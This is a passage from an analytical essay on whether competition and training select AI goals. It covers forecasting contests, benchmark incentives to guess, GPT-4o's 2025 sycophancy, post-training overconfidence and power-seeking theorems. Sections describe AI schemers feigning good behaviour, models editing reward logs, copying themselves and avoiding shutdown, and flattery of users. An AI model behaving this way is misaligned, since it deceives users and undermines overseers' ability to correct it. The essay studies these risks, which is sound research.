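| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 4 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | 3 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 55 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 267 |

The professionals won three of the first four rounds by a statistically significant margin. Their lead in summer 2026 was too small, given the variation between questions, to be evidence of greater skill. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

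Metaculus forms the bot team in these comparisons from the ten bots with the best records on questions that the professionals don't answer. In summer 2026, a team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by 12.08 points a question. So bots that had been accurate on one set of questions were also accurate on another, which is necessary for selection for accuracy to work.

It is less clear how much the contest itself improved the bots. Builders compete for prizes and can revise their bots between questions, but much of the improvement probably came from better language models, which AI companies had trained for other purposes. The contest then selected the builders who used those models well.

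The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result from another contest, which compares AI systems with superforecasters (people with exceptional forecasting records). ForecastBench shows entrants the market price on some questions, so they can do fairly well by copying it, as the uninformed traders in Sciubba's model did.

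Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that a perfect hit rate is unimpressive if the questions are about whether the sun will rise. Contests therefore compare forecasters with one another and, like markets, reward being less wrong than the competition. They also need questions that events will settle clearly and soon, so they can't yet show whether a bot that is excellent at predicting next quarter's car deliveries is badly wrong about the next 50 years.

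### When an answer key decides

Many influential tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose two models take a test of 1,000 questions. Each can reliably answer 600 and has a 20% chance of guessing right on each of the other 400. The first model answers "I don't know" to those 400 and scores 600. The second guesses on all of them and scores about 680, but gives about 320 false answers. A developer who keeps the model with the higher score will keep the one that guesses.

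Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models still invent facts after extensive training because most tests reward guessing. When a wrong answer scores the same as "I don't know", any answer with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine mark answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, scores answers on a scale, but its rubric may rank an admission of ignorance below a fair answer that contains an invented fact.

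Their remedy is to choose a confidence threshold t and deduct t / (1 − t) points for each wrong answer. If a model's best answer has a chance p of being right, answering is then worth

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

on average, which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. For a threshold of 0.75, the deduction is 3 points. (The paper prints 2, which is a slip.) In the example, the model that guesses would score about 680 − 960, or −280, while the cautious model would keep its 600. Kalai and colleagues want each question to state the threshold, so that models know the rule. They also want the change made in the main benchmarks, because one more specialised test for invented facts would have little influence if all the others still rewarded guessing.

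A model that guesses need not have false beliefs, because its answer, like the fraud detector's label, is a decision rather than a report of what it believes. To guess well, it has to know which answer is most likely, so these tests do select for knowledge. But they don't reward the model for knowing how likely that answer is, or for saying so. If a test asks for a stranger's birthday, a date with a 1 in 365 chance of being right still scores better on average than "I don't know", and the model gains nothing by saying that it is guessing.

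### When users decide

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to restore the previous version on 28 April. Its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The update combined several changes that had each looked like an improvement, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that the user ratings probably increased the flattery because they sometimes favour agreeable answers.

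User approval then influenced the decision to release the model. OpenAI let a small number of people try the update, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company's release checks didn't test for flattery, and it gave more weight to the users' response.

A little arithmetic shows why approval can reward agreement over accuracy. Suppose that a user is mistaken about something, and the model can either agree or correct them. Let s be the share of mistaken users who approve of being corrected, and let d be the share who, after the model agrees with them, find out that they were wrong before rating the answer. If those users then give a thumbs-down and everyone else is pleased, agreement wins the approval of 1 − d of the mistaken users and correction wins the approval of s. Correction does better only if

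s + d > 1

If half of mistaken users welcome correction and a tenth discover their error before rating the answer, 90% will approve of an answer that agrees with them and 50% will approve of one that corrects them. In this example, a reward based on ratings selects for accuracy only among users who already want it or who can check the answer. A programmer whose code crashes quickly learns that the answer was wrong, but someone who asks whether to confront their boss may never know if the advice was bad.

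The episode is fairly strong evidence that users' immediate ratings can favour flattery, since OpenAI had the most reason to notice the problem and still had favourable results when it released the model. It is weaker evidence about competition as a whole, because within four days OpenAI had seen how the model behaved in general use and started to withdraw it, and it then added tests for flattery to its release process. So a developer can correct a fault that user ratings reward if the fault is obvious enough, but milder flattery might have survived. Experiments that train models on an audience's approval have also produced dishonesty, as a later section describes.

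### Calibration before and after preference training

Before any graders or users interact with a language model, it is pretrained to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. The penalty for each prediction is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. This is essentially the scoring rule of the forecasting contests, applied to text instead of events, and it rewards honest probabilities.

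Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, offer an explanation of how this makes a model calibrated about whole answers as well as single tokens. If a model puts 70% on its top answer to certain questions but is right only 60% of the time, its average penalty is 0.696, counting each answer as either right or wrong. Lowering its confidence to 60% would reduce the penalty to 0.673. Nakkiran and colleagues assume that pretraining finds improvements this simple, so little miscalibration of this kind should remain.

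This explanation applies only if the model can estimate the probability of its most likely answer before it starts writing, because it needs that estimate to shift probability away from the answer. It can often make the estimate for a short reply, but usually not when it is going to work through a problem step by step, because the answer then depends on steps it hasn't written yet.

Nakkiran and colleagues tested this on models with 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. They asked a model each question many times, grouped answers that meant the same thing, and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. Base models, which have had only pretraining, were reliably calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but not when they reasoned step by step. Models with further training as assistants weren't reliably calibrated either. So step-by-step reasoning, which made Pilgrim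 and colleagues' agents much more accurate, can make a model's confidence less trustworthy.

This further training, called post-training, can harm calibration. Kalai and colleagues reprint a 2023 OpenAI chart in which GPT-4 is well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and clearly less so after reinforcement learning.

The newest measurements come from Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*. They put about 22,000 factual questions to five pairs of models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Each pair consisted of a base model and the assistant that its developer had made from it. Answers that were wrong but had a confidence of at least 95% became 10 to 35 times as common after post-training. That is a dramatic figure, but the assistants also gave many more confident answers that were right. It is more informative to ask how often a confident answer was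 correct, which their counts make easy to work out:

| Model | Confident answers, base | Share correct | Confident answers, assistant | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 2,475 | 96% | 5,499 | 75% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1,935 | 97% | 6,908 | 74% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 1,444 | 97% | 5,592 | 89% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 1,746 | 97% | 5,326 | 89% |
| Qwen3-14B | 2,831 | 96% | 8,788 | 77% |

A calibrated model would be right at least 95% of the time on these answers. All the base models were, but the assistants fell short by 6 to 21 percentage points. The assistants' overall accuracy was also 8 to 11 percentage points lower than the base models'.

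Huang and colleagues' measure of confidence may exaggerate the problem. They took the geometric mean of the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer, which is high for any answer padded with predictable words. If a model gives the crucial token a probability of 0.4 and 19 others a probability close to 1, the mean is about 0.955, and the answer counts as confident. This may inflate assistants' confidence more than base models', because assistants tend to answer in fuller sentences. But when the researchers repeated the questions with some randomness, the assistants kept returning to the same false answer in 68% of cases, so padding probably doesn't explain most of these errors.

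It is also uncertain how much of the change lies in the models themselves. Huang and colleagues attribute most of it to the models' altered weights rather than to the chat format in which people use them. When they gave three assistants the same bare prompts as the base models, the assistants still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors. But removing the chat format also eliminated about half of the assistants' extra errors for Mistral-7B, two thirds for Qwen3-8B and 85% for LLaMA-3-8B. By that measure, the format accounts for at least as much of the change as the weights.

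Several parts of post-training may contribute to overconfidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* points to reward models, which companies train to score responses by predicting human preferences.

The paper, from 2026, cites evidence that these judges often prefer confident answers whether or not they are correct, so the model learns to sound sure. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) attributes the problem to developers' priorities, because they train for what they measure and seldom measure calibration. It also cites a finding that assistants are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own than when a user supplies it.

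Huang and colleagues examined direct preference optimisation, a common method that trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. The standard method doesn't limit the gap between the two probabilities, even when the model has no knowledge that supports either answer. When they capped the gap in one model, confident errors fell by up to 35% compared with the standard method.

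Developers can also reward calibration directly. Suppose a model must state its confidence in an answer, and its penalty is the squared difference between that confidence and the result, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A model with a 30% chance of being right has an average penalty of 0.21 if it says 30%, and 0.57 if it says 90%. *CALIBER* (2026) tested several ways of adding a reward for calibration to the usual reward for correct answers. Its own method gave the best balance between the two for a model with 7 billion parameters and kept calibration error low for one with 30 billion.

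An easier option is to correct a model's confidence afterwards. In *BAS* (2026), five models were very overconfident on a set of factual questions, with calibration errors typically between 60% and 90%. Adjusting their stated confidence to match their past record brought the errors down to a few per cent. But this doesn't necessarily help anyone tell right answers from wrong ones. If a model's confidence is always 95% and it is right 20% of the time, its corrected confidence will be 20% for every answer, right or wrong.

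The damage to calibration therefore comes from particular rewards, and making models useful does not have to cause it. The forecasting contests support this, because the leading bots run on models that have been through post-training, and their probabilities are now about as good as the professionals'. Huang and colleagues' results come from fairly small open models, and the largest commercial ones may behave differently.

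### What a model represents and what it says

All these measurements are of a model's answers and the probabilities it gives them. A model could have accurate internal beliefs and still make overconfident statements, just as a salesman can know a car's faults while praising it.

There is some evidence that models retain better information than their answers convey. *BaseCal* (2026) recovers calibrated confidence from the hidden states of post-trained models, which would be impossible if those states contained no information about which answers were likely to be right.

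Huang and colleagues got less encouraging results when they read off the word that each layer of Mistral-7B favoured as it produced an answer. The answer emerged only in the last 15% or so of the layers, and confident false answers took shape in much the same way as confident true ones, with no early sign of error. Disagreement between repeated answers to the same question was a fairly good sign of error in base models, but barely better than chance in assistants. These findings don't contradict *BaseCal*, because looking only at each layer's favoured word would miss information that a network stores in another form.

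In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that neural networks represent data in increasingly similar ways as they grow, even when one network models images and another models text. They suggested that the networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. If so, competition between developers would be pushing their systems towards the same beliefs, whatever the developers wanted to use them for.

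A representation here is the list of numbers a network computes for an input, and researchers compare two networks by checking whether they treat the same inputs as similar. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that size alone can inflate the similarity scores. Larger networks use longer lists, and several standard measures give longer lists higher scores even when the lists are unrelated. Larger networks also have more layers, and researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two networks with 12 layers each allow 144 comparisons and two with 48 allow 2,304, so the larger pair has more chances to get a high score by luck.

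To remove these effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the inputs, so that a photograph of a dog might be paired with a caption about a bridge, and counted only similarity beyond what the shuffled data produced. Most of the convergence on measures of overall similarity then disappeared. The networks still agreed significantly more often than chance about which inputs were closest to which, but not about how far apart those inputs were. By chance, two unrelated networks that each picked an item's ten nearest neighbours from 1,000 others would agree on about 1% of them.

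You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, replied that this comparison mixed up two things, because the measure of neighbours ignores distances while the measures of overall similarity depend on them. So they devised an overall measure that ignores distances too. For each model, they connected all the inputs into a single network with the shortest possible total length of links, then counted the links that two models shared. On this measure, models became more alike as they became more capable, even after Gröger and colleagues' correction. When the measure also required the lengths of the links to match, agreement dropped and the trend faded. The same pattern appeared in models of video and text.

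The evidence therefore supports a weaker form of the hypothesis. Capable models increasingly represent the same things as alike, both among close neighbours and across the whole collection, but the degrees of similarity they assign match much less closely. This fits the theorems on world models, which imply that competent agents must represent the distinctions their tasks depend on.

But models can agree and still be wrong. A model of images and a model of text might both place dolphins nearer to sharks than to cows, although dolphins are much more closely related to cows. Models that learn from the same websites can also pick up the same mistakes. Agreement between images and text is better evidence of accuracy, because photographs aren't copied from what people have written. But people choose what to photograph as well as what to write about, so the two sources are only partly independent.

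## Why might competition leave final goals open?

If capable networks come to represent the world in similar ways, they might also come to behave in similar ways, even when they want different things. This is the main reason for thinking that competition leaves final goals open. The argument has three steps:

1. Selection acts on what agents do.
2. While they are competing, capable agents with many different final goals do much the same things.
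3. So selection can't favour one of those goals over another.

The orthogonality thesis supplies the variety of goals, and instrumental convergence supplies the similar conduct.

### Different goals, similar conduct

According to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, a very intelligent agent wouldn't necessarily discover what is worth wanting and then want it. It might have a desire strong enough to override its moral beliefs, or it might plan very well without ever forming any. Bostrom mentions David Hume's view that beliefs alone can't motivate anyone, but the thesis doesn't depend on it. Bostrom does allow some exceptions. A very simple mind may lack the memory for complicated goals, and an intelligent agent that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

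Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends the narrower thesis that superintelligent agents with almost any goal can exist, and that if people can build AI of human-level intelligence, they can build it with any goal. By contrast, *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls stories about AI turning the Earth into paperclips highly unrealistic because they assume an absolute separation between intelligence and values. A milder version of this objection, the "obliqueness thesis", is that intelligence and values are only partly independent. Neither objection shows that strange combinations of intelligence and goals are impossible, but competition can only leave goals open among the agents that people actually build.

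In a 2008 talk, Omohundro argued that AI systems would behave similarly whatever their goals and however they were built, because they "are all subject to the same kinds of pressures." In his example, a chess-playing robot would copy itself onto other machines and steal resources, much as a robot with any other ambitious goal would.

Bostrom describes an AI whose only final goal is to calculate the digits of pi. It might behave well while that helps it calculate more digits, then destroy people once it expects that to help more. Until then, a selection process based only on conduct can't distinguish it from an AI that cares about people.

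Two of Bostrom's qualifications weaken the argument, because the agents that compete are those of similar power. His clearest example of convergence is an agent with no serious rivals. He writes that strategy complicates matters among agents of similar power in ways that nobody fully understands.

He also points out that others may be able to see an agent's goals and care what they are. An agent that visibly values keeping promises for its own sake may get better deals, so an agent could have a reason to adopt that goal. Customers might prefer to trade with the malaria charity's agent because they like where the money goes. Its goal would then help it win even if it traded exactly as the stamp collector's agent does.

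### Counting the goals that favour survival

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) state part of the convergence thesis mathematically. They represent an environment as a set of states with rules for moving between them, and a goal as a reward function, which gives each state a number. They then keep the environment fixed and ask which actions are best for most reward functions.

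Suppose a robot must settle permanently into one of four states: switched off, painting, gardening or playing chess. It is patient enough that only the final state matters. Any four different rewards can be assigned to these states in 24 ways. Being switched off gets the highest reward in 6 of them, so the best policy avoids it in the other 18. With 999 activities instead of three, the best policy would avoid being switched off in 99.9% of the assignments.

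Turner and colleagues prove a more general version and apply it to the video game Pac-Man. A player who dies immediately can no longer reach thousands of other outcomes. Staying alive is therefore best under most reward functions, even though most of them look nothing like the game's real score.

"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines the power of a state as how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over many reward functions. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a robot that has to stay switched off gets 0.5 on average. A robot that can choose between two permanent states gets the larger of two random numbers, which averages 0.67, and with three states the average is 0.75.

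Of the 18 goals that give a robot reason to stay on, six are best served by painting, six by gardening and six by chess. A competition in which robots only have to keep running can't select among these goals, but one that rewards good gardens can. Robots with the remaining six goals let themselves be switched off and disappear. So instrumental convergence implies that competition removes some goals, such as wanting to finish one job and then stop. Competition could leave open only the goals that an agent serves by continuing to compete.

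The result also depends on how much an agent values later rewards. Turner and colleagues note that if rewards are random and an agent cares only about the next state, it is equally likely to favour either branch of a fork, however many options lie beyond. Their theorems cover optimal agents in finite environments, though *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) reports that later work extended the results to some suboptimal agents and to agents that learn their own goals. The theorems don't establish when power-seeking would come at the expense of other agents, which matters a great deal in a competition.

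Turner and colleagues also give equal weight to every way of assigning the rewards, though they acknowledge that some are more likely than others because designers usually try to specify a good reward.

### What would random desires favour?

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow considers a superintelligent agent whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. On average, it wants no outcome more than any other, and how much it wants one outcome is independent of how much it wants another. Gallow proves that, for any two actions, such an agent is as likely to prefer one as the other.

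This is consistent with Turner and colleagues' work. Suppose an agent has ten possible plans, nine of which begin with earning money. Each plan is equally likely to be its favourite, but there is a 90% chance that its favourite begins with earning money.

Gallow does find three biases. The agent tends to leave less to chance, give itself more choices later, and keep its current desires. The bias towards later choices works the same way as the ten plans. If the agent can take a prize today or wait for one of four others, there is only a one-in-five chance that today's prize is the one it wants most, so it will probably wait.

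But an option that leads to more choices can also be more dangerous. In another of Gallow's examples, the agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, which lets it choose again if it survives. An agent with random desires will probably play, because it has no particular reason to think death is worse than anything else.

The bias towards keeping desires matters for selection because a goal can persist through competition only if the agents that have it don't change it. Suppose an agent can either keep its desires and choose between two outcomes, or change its desires and get a third. If each of the three outcomes is equally likely to be the one it wants most, it will keep its desires two-thirds of the time. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that an agent can be rational about means without preserving its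 goals. If they are right, goals could drift even among very capable agents.

Gallow also distinguishes what would be useful to have from what is worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help most people get what they want, but few try to become one, because they would rather spend their time on other things. Thorstad (2026) makes a similar distinction in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare.

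Thorstad criticizes the argument that AI systems will seek enough power to disempower humanity, but his example counts at least as strongly against the claim that competition can't distinguish between goals. A trader that refuses to steal and one that doesn't mind stealing both want money, but they won't always make the same amount. Selection can act on even small differences in how far agents will go for money.

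*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defends the idea that power is a convergent goal but finds it of limited use for prediction, because in many situations none of an agent's options clearly offers more power than the others. The idea is more informative when agents have a chance of getting absolute or nearly absolute power, which most commercial competition doesn't offer.

But competition can produce similar conduct even where instrumental convergence would not. If a market bankrupts every trader that doesn't try hard to make money, the survivors will all try hard, whether or not most possible goals would have led them to. The market does this by removing traders whose goals led them to act differently, and the goals that remain may still be very diverse. The charity's agent and the collector's agent could both survive, provided that each can match the most profitable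 strategy. The assumption that they can is called the strategy-stealing assumption, and it has to be defended separately.

### Three motives behind the same code

Training makes motives compete inside a single model. The late 2025 essay *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* presents an example coding agent as a causal graph. In the graph, the model's actions affect which tests it passes and what score the judge gives it, and these affect its reward. Reward then affects how much influence a motive has once people start using the model, and that influence has consequences in the world.

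To predict whether training will strengthen a motive, we can find what the motive aims at on the graph and check whether pursuing it would also lead to influence. Suppose a model wants a high number in the log file where its developers record rewards. If it can't edit the file, it has to pass the tests to get that number, so training strengthens the motive. If it can edit the file without changing the reward used in training, it may do that instead, and training then doesn't strengthen the motive. Whether training favors a goal can therefore depend on what the model is able to do.

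Three families of motive do about as well as possible on this graph:

| Family | What the model wants | Why the motive does well | When the model behaves differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seekers | Reward, or influence itself | The model aims at being selected, or at something that leads directly to it | When someone offers reward for doing harm |
| Schemers | Something that influence makes possible, such as more paperclips in the long run | The model has to be selected first | When another route looks better, such as copying itself elsewhere |
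| Kludges | A patchwork of things that go with reward, such as passing tests and pleasing the judge | Together, they add up to a high score | In situations that the patchwork doesn't cover |

These motives are not exactly equal, because the situations in the last column can arise before a developer releases the model. For example, developers can run an "honest test", truthfully offering a model high reward for bad behaviour in a sealed environment. A model that wants reward will accept, even if it knows the developers will then retrain it, but a model that wants influence will refuse, and so will a competent schemer.

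Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) warns that developers who keep removing the models that fail such tests may end up with models whose motives are harder to notice. The tests select between goals, but they may not select the one the developers wanted.

Details of the reward can also lead training to favour one of two motives that would otherwise do equally well. Redwood Research compares a model that wants the most reward over a whole task with a model in which each action aims only at its own "return", the sum of the rewards that follow it, with later ones discounted. If the only reward comes at the end, the two behave identically. But suppose an action can bring 10 points immediately or 10.5 points one step later, and each step of delay reduces a reward's weight by 10%. The first model waits because 10.5 is the higher total, while the second takes the 10 points because the return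 from waiting is only 9.45. If training strengthens actions according to their return, it will favour the second model.

### Open goals and likely goals

If selection doesn't determine a goal, it doesn't follow that all goals are equally likely. The essay compares selection to updating probabilities on evidence, and a simple formula expresses the idea:

odds after selection = odds before × relative fitness

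Suppose 99 agents work for the charity for every one that works for the collector. If both goals are equally fit (a relative fitness of 1), the expected ratio stays at 99 to 1 however long they compete. Competition leaves goals open in the sense that it doesn't change these odds, but a randomly chosen agent is still much more likely to work for the malaria charity.

This also doesn't mean that a variety of goals will survive. If a market holds only 20 agents and replaces failed ones with copies of others, luck will eventually leave every agent with the same goal. A goal that has no effect on profits and starts with one agent in 20 has a 5% chance of spreading to all of them. A single founding line usually took over Pilgrim and colleagues' market when words cost money. Such a takeover would also have spread any harmless quirk the founder had.

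Even if two goals do almost equally well in competition, a small advantage for one can compound over many rounds. If working for the collector multiplied an agent's odds by 1.01 in each round, the two goals would be equally common after about 460 rounds. The argument for open goals therefore works best over short periods, or where the advantage is much smaller.

When fitness doesn't decide between motives, other features of training do. The essay discusses several:

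- **Simplicity.** Training may favour one goal that applies everywhere over a long list of separate rules.
- **Speed.** A model that simply wants reward can skip the reasoning from a distant goal to the need for reward. A habit may be faster still.
- **Starting point.** Today's models still resemble the text they learned from. Many never discover some of the tricks that would earn them more reward.
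- **History.** If a model gets caught cheating early on, it may never try a subtler version that would have worked.

Redwood Research adds that a model can lose reasoning it never needs. A schemer has to keep checking whether being selected still serves its long-term goal. If the answer in training is always yes, the check never changes the model's behavior, so the model may stop checking and end up wanting reward for its own sake.

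The essay also mentions a counting argument that schemers greatly outnumber models that simply want reward, because there are a great many possible long-term goals and nearly all of them would lead a model to scheme. According to one reply, such arguments are invalid unless they take into account which solutions neural networks tend to learn. This is a good objection. There are far more ways to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with some other number than with 10, but that is no reason to expect a trained network to give some other number. The same objection applies to treating Turner and colleagues' count of reward functions, or Gallow's random desires, as a forecast of what real systems will want.

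Other replies pointed out omissions. The model barely covers reflection, through which a capable AI might examine and revise its motives. One commenter asked about systems that keep learning after release, and the author answered that one would then have to predict a system's motives at a particular time. Another noted that AI companies also shape motives with written descriptions of the character they want, which is hard to fit into a model based on reward. The author replied that the graph could include such methods as a more complicated kind of selection.

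These omissions all concern influences on goals other than competition for reward. If those influences are strong, final goals could be predictable even though competition leaves them open. For instance, a developer that successfully trains a model to care about honesty has made that goal likely without making it more profitable.

### Are models' preferences converging?

Some evidence suggests that language models' preferences are becoming more alike, which is surprising if competition leaves goals open. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues asked many models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a sum of money or saving someone's life. They then tried to account for each model's choices by assigning a number to each outcome. The numbers fitted the choices better for models that scored higher on a test of general knowledge, and were also more similar across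 those models.

The better fit means that the more capable models were more coherent. For example, they were less likely to prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Omohundro predicted that competition would remove such circular preferences, because rivals can exploit them. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will keep paying to travel and never be satisfied. But nobody was exploiting the language models' circular preferences in this way during pretraining, so some of their coherence probably has another source. Two perfectly coherent agents can also want opposite things, so only the models' growing similarity bears directly on whether final goals stay open.

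Later work gives reasons for caution about the measurements. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), found that small changes to the format of questions about values can greatly change models' answers. When they let GPT-4o say it had no preference between lives in different countries, much of its apparent ranking disappeared. A forced choice can make a slight leaning, or a habit of picking the first option, look like a firm value.

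The blogger Arctotherium repeated the comparison of lives with newer models in *LLM Exchange Rates Updated* (2025). Most still appeared to value some groups' lives far more than others', but xAI's Grok 4 Fast valued them about equally. Although the method has the same weakness as the original, Grok's result suggests that a model can be highly capable without sharing the others' preferences.

Even if the convergence is real, similar training is a more likely cause than competition. Rival companies train their models on much of the same text, use similar methods to turn them into assistants, and sometimes train on one another's outputs. Mazeika and colleagues ranked models by ability, not by market success. To show that competition was responsible, researchers would have to find that models which won more customers had converged more than equally capable models trained on the same data.

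More capable models could also give similar answers about values without having similar goals. A more capable model is better at predicting what a thoughtful person, or a typical AI assistant, would say when asked about values. If two models answer by making that prediction, their answers will converge as their predictions improve. The similarity would then partly reflect agreement about how people and assistants talk, rather than about what matters.

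## Can an agent with any values copy the winning strategy?

According to the strategy-stealing assumption, an agent with any values can copy the winning strategy, so values never put an agent at a competitive disadvantage. The assumption holds fairly well for patient agents that want resources to use later. It fails when winning uses up or damages the things an agent cares about.

### An argument from games

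In mathematics, "strategy stealing" is an argument about certain games in which an extra move never hurts, such as noughts and crosses. Suppose the second player had a strategy that always won. The first player could make any opening move and then follow the same strategy, as if playing second. Both players would then win, which is impossible, so the second player can't have such a strategy.

Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) applies the idea to AI systems whose goals conflict with people's. It assumes that for any strategy such a system could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans with similar resources has an analogous strategy that would gain them a similar amount of "flexible influence". They could later use this influence for whatever they turned out to want.

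He needed this assumption for an argument by Jessica Taylor. Suppose people control 99% of the world's resources and an AI controls 1%. People can divide into 99 groups, each with the same resources as the AI. If every group copies the AI's strategy, all 100 parties should expect equal influence, so people as a whole should end up with 99% of it.

Taylor's argument also requires one party's gain to be another's loss, which isn't true of wars. Suppose two equally strong agents can each launch an attack that wins everything 70% of the time and ruins both sides otherwise. If neither attacks, each has an even chance of ending up in control. One of them, a collector, cares only about winning. It values an attack at 0.7 of a victory and peace at 0.5, so it will attack if it gets the chance.

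The other agent is an altruist, and it moves first. It thinks a victory for the collector would be 80% as good as its own, because people would survive either way. Attacking is worth 0.7 to the altruist, waiting for the collector to attack is worth 0.7 × 0.8, or 0.56, and surrendering is worth 0.8. The altruist therefore surrenders, although it could have copied the collector's strategy exactly.

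Christiano lists threats of this kind among the ways his assumption could fail. Several of his other exceptions favour goals that are simple or easy to check. Developers can more easily train an AI to acquire stamps than to make people's lives go well, because stamps are easy to count. Institutions and alliances are also easier to organise around a simple goal. People may also be at a disadvantage because they have to stay alive to work out what they want, and because others can talk them out of their values.

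In the comments on Christiano's essay, Wei Dai objected that an AI that respects its user's present wishes will also respect the user's mistakes. The user may not understand a subtle strategy and so never approve it, while a rival AI uses it freely. Christiano replied that he meant broad wishes, such as gaining influence to use later, and what the user would want on reflection. This reply works only if the AI can predict the results of that reflection, which may be difficult.

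They also disagreed about people who care little about the distant future. Christiano thought their short-term focus would give AI systems with long-term goals a one-time advantage without changing the rest of the argument. Dai answered that even a one-time loss could deprive people of much of the future's potential value.

### Spending now or later

Suppose two agents start with equal resources and earn the same return. One reinvests everything, while the other spends 1% of its resources on malaria nets each period and reinvests the rest. After 500 periods, the first agent's lead is

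1 / 0.99^500 ≈ 152

so the charity's agent holds less than 1% of their combined resources. The rate of return makes no difference to this ratio, because it multiplies both fortunes equally.

The charity's agent can keep up with its rival if it can defer its spending. If it reinvests everything for 500 periods, it will be as rich as its rival and can then spend its whole fortune on nets. With a return of 2% a period, it will have about 20,000 times what it started with. Had it spent 1% each period, its spending and remaining wealth would total only 264 times its starting resources. Deferring for only part of the time also helps a great deal. If the agent waits 400 periods and then spends 1% in each of the last 100, its rival will be only 2.7 times as rich.

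The same reasoning applies to civilisations that compete to settle distant galaxies with self-copying probes. A probe that will eventually build happy societies has to carry extra instructions, but these would take up very little of its memory. If they slowed it by one part in a trillion, it would arrive less than four days late after a ten-billion-year journey, and chance collisions and detours would probably matter more.

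Even a handicap this small would eventually decide an endless race. But the race for new galaxies must end, because the expansion of the universe carries distant ones out of reach. A patient altruist can then start using its resources to help others without losing more territory.

But some goals, such as preventing malaria deaths this year, can't be deferred. Deferral also requires an agent to keep the same goal and resist spending for as long as the race lasts.

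If an agent can't defer its spending, its survival may depend on how easily it can defend itself. Suppose that after 500 periods, the richer agent in the example tries to seize everything the charity's agent has left. If it takes 1,000 dollars of attack to overcome one dollar of defence, the charity's agent can hold out against its rival's entire fortune by putting about 15% of its own into defence. If 100 dollars of attack is enough, the charity's agent will lose even if it puts everything into defence. Easy defence therefore makes falling behind safer, but it doesn't help the slower agent claim new resources before its rival does.

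### Agents that want only growth

An agent can defer its goals while it competes if the resources it needs for them still exist when the competition ends. Some ways of competing destroy those resources, and an agent that values growth for its own sake has no reason to mind.

Suppose two agents compete for 100 star systems. Either can expand faster by burning 40% of every system it reaches as fuel. If neither does, each gets 50 systems. If only one does, it reaches 90 and has the equivalent of 54 left, while the other gets 10. If both do, each reaches 50 and has the equivalent of 30 left.

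When both agents want systems they can use, each does better by burning fuel whatever the other does, so both end up with 30 instead of 50. An arms race has the same structure. Both sides would welcome an enforceable agreement to slow down because it would make them better off, but it is hard for each to make promises the other can trust. Better technology for monitoring and commitment might help.

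An agreement can't solve the problem if one agent wants only to expand as fast as possible. That agent would lose by slowing down, and it doesn't mind burning systems. Its rival can copy the strategy and finish with 30 usable systems, but can't get 50 by negotiating. The rival could make a deal with an agent that just wanted more territory. For example, it could offer 55 systems in return for expanding slowly and keep 45 for itself, which is better for both than burning fuel.

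The remaining option is for governments to forbid anyone to create growth-only agents, or to keep such agents from becoming powerful. But a government powerful enough to enforce this everywhere could also suppress harmless values and useful competition.

Competition puts some pressure on agents to value growth for its own sake, because an agent with no other use for its resources never has to decide when to stop growing. Valuing only growth may seem contrived, since almost everyone who wants resources wants them for something. How much this pressure matters depends on whether any agents with such values enter the competition, and on how much faster they can grow by using up resources that others want to keep.

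### Scruples, dependants and doubts

Other values can be a disadvantage even when nobody wants growth for its own sake. An agent that refuses to lie or steal will lose to an unscrupulous one wherever cheating is profitable, even if it knows the winning strategy. If fraud adds 0.5% to a trader's wealth each period, a fraudster will be about 12 times as rich as an equally skilled honest trader after 500 periods. Where others can detect fraud and refuse to deal with cheats, honesty may be more profitable.

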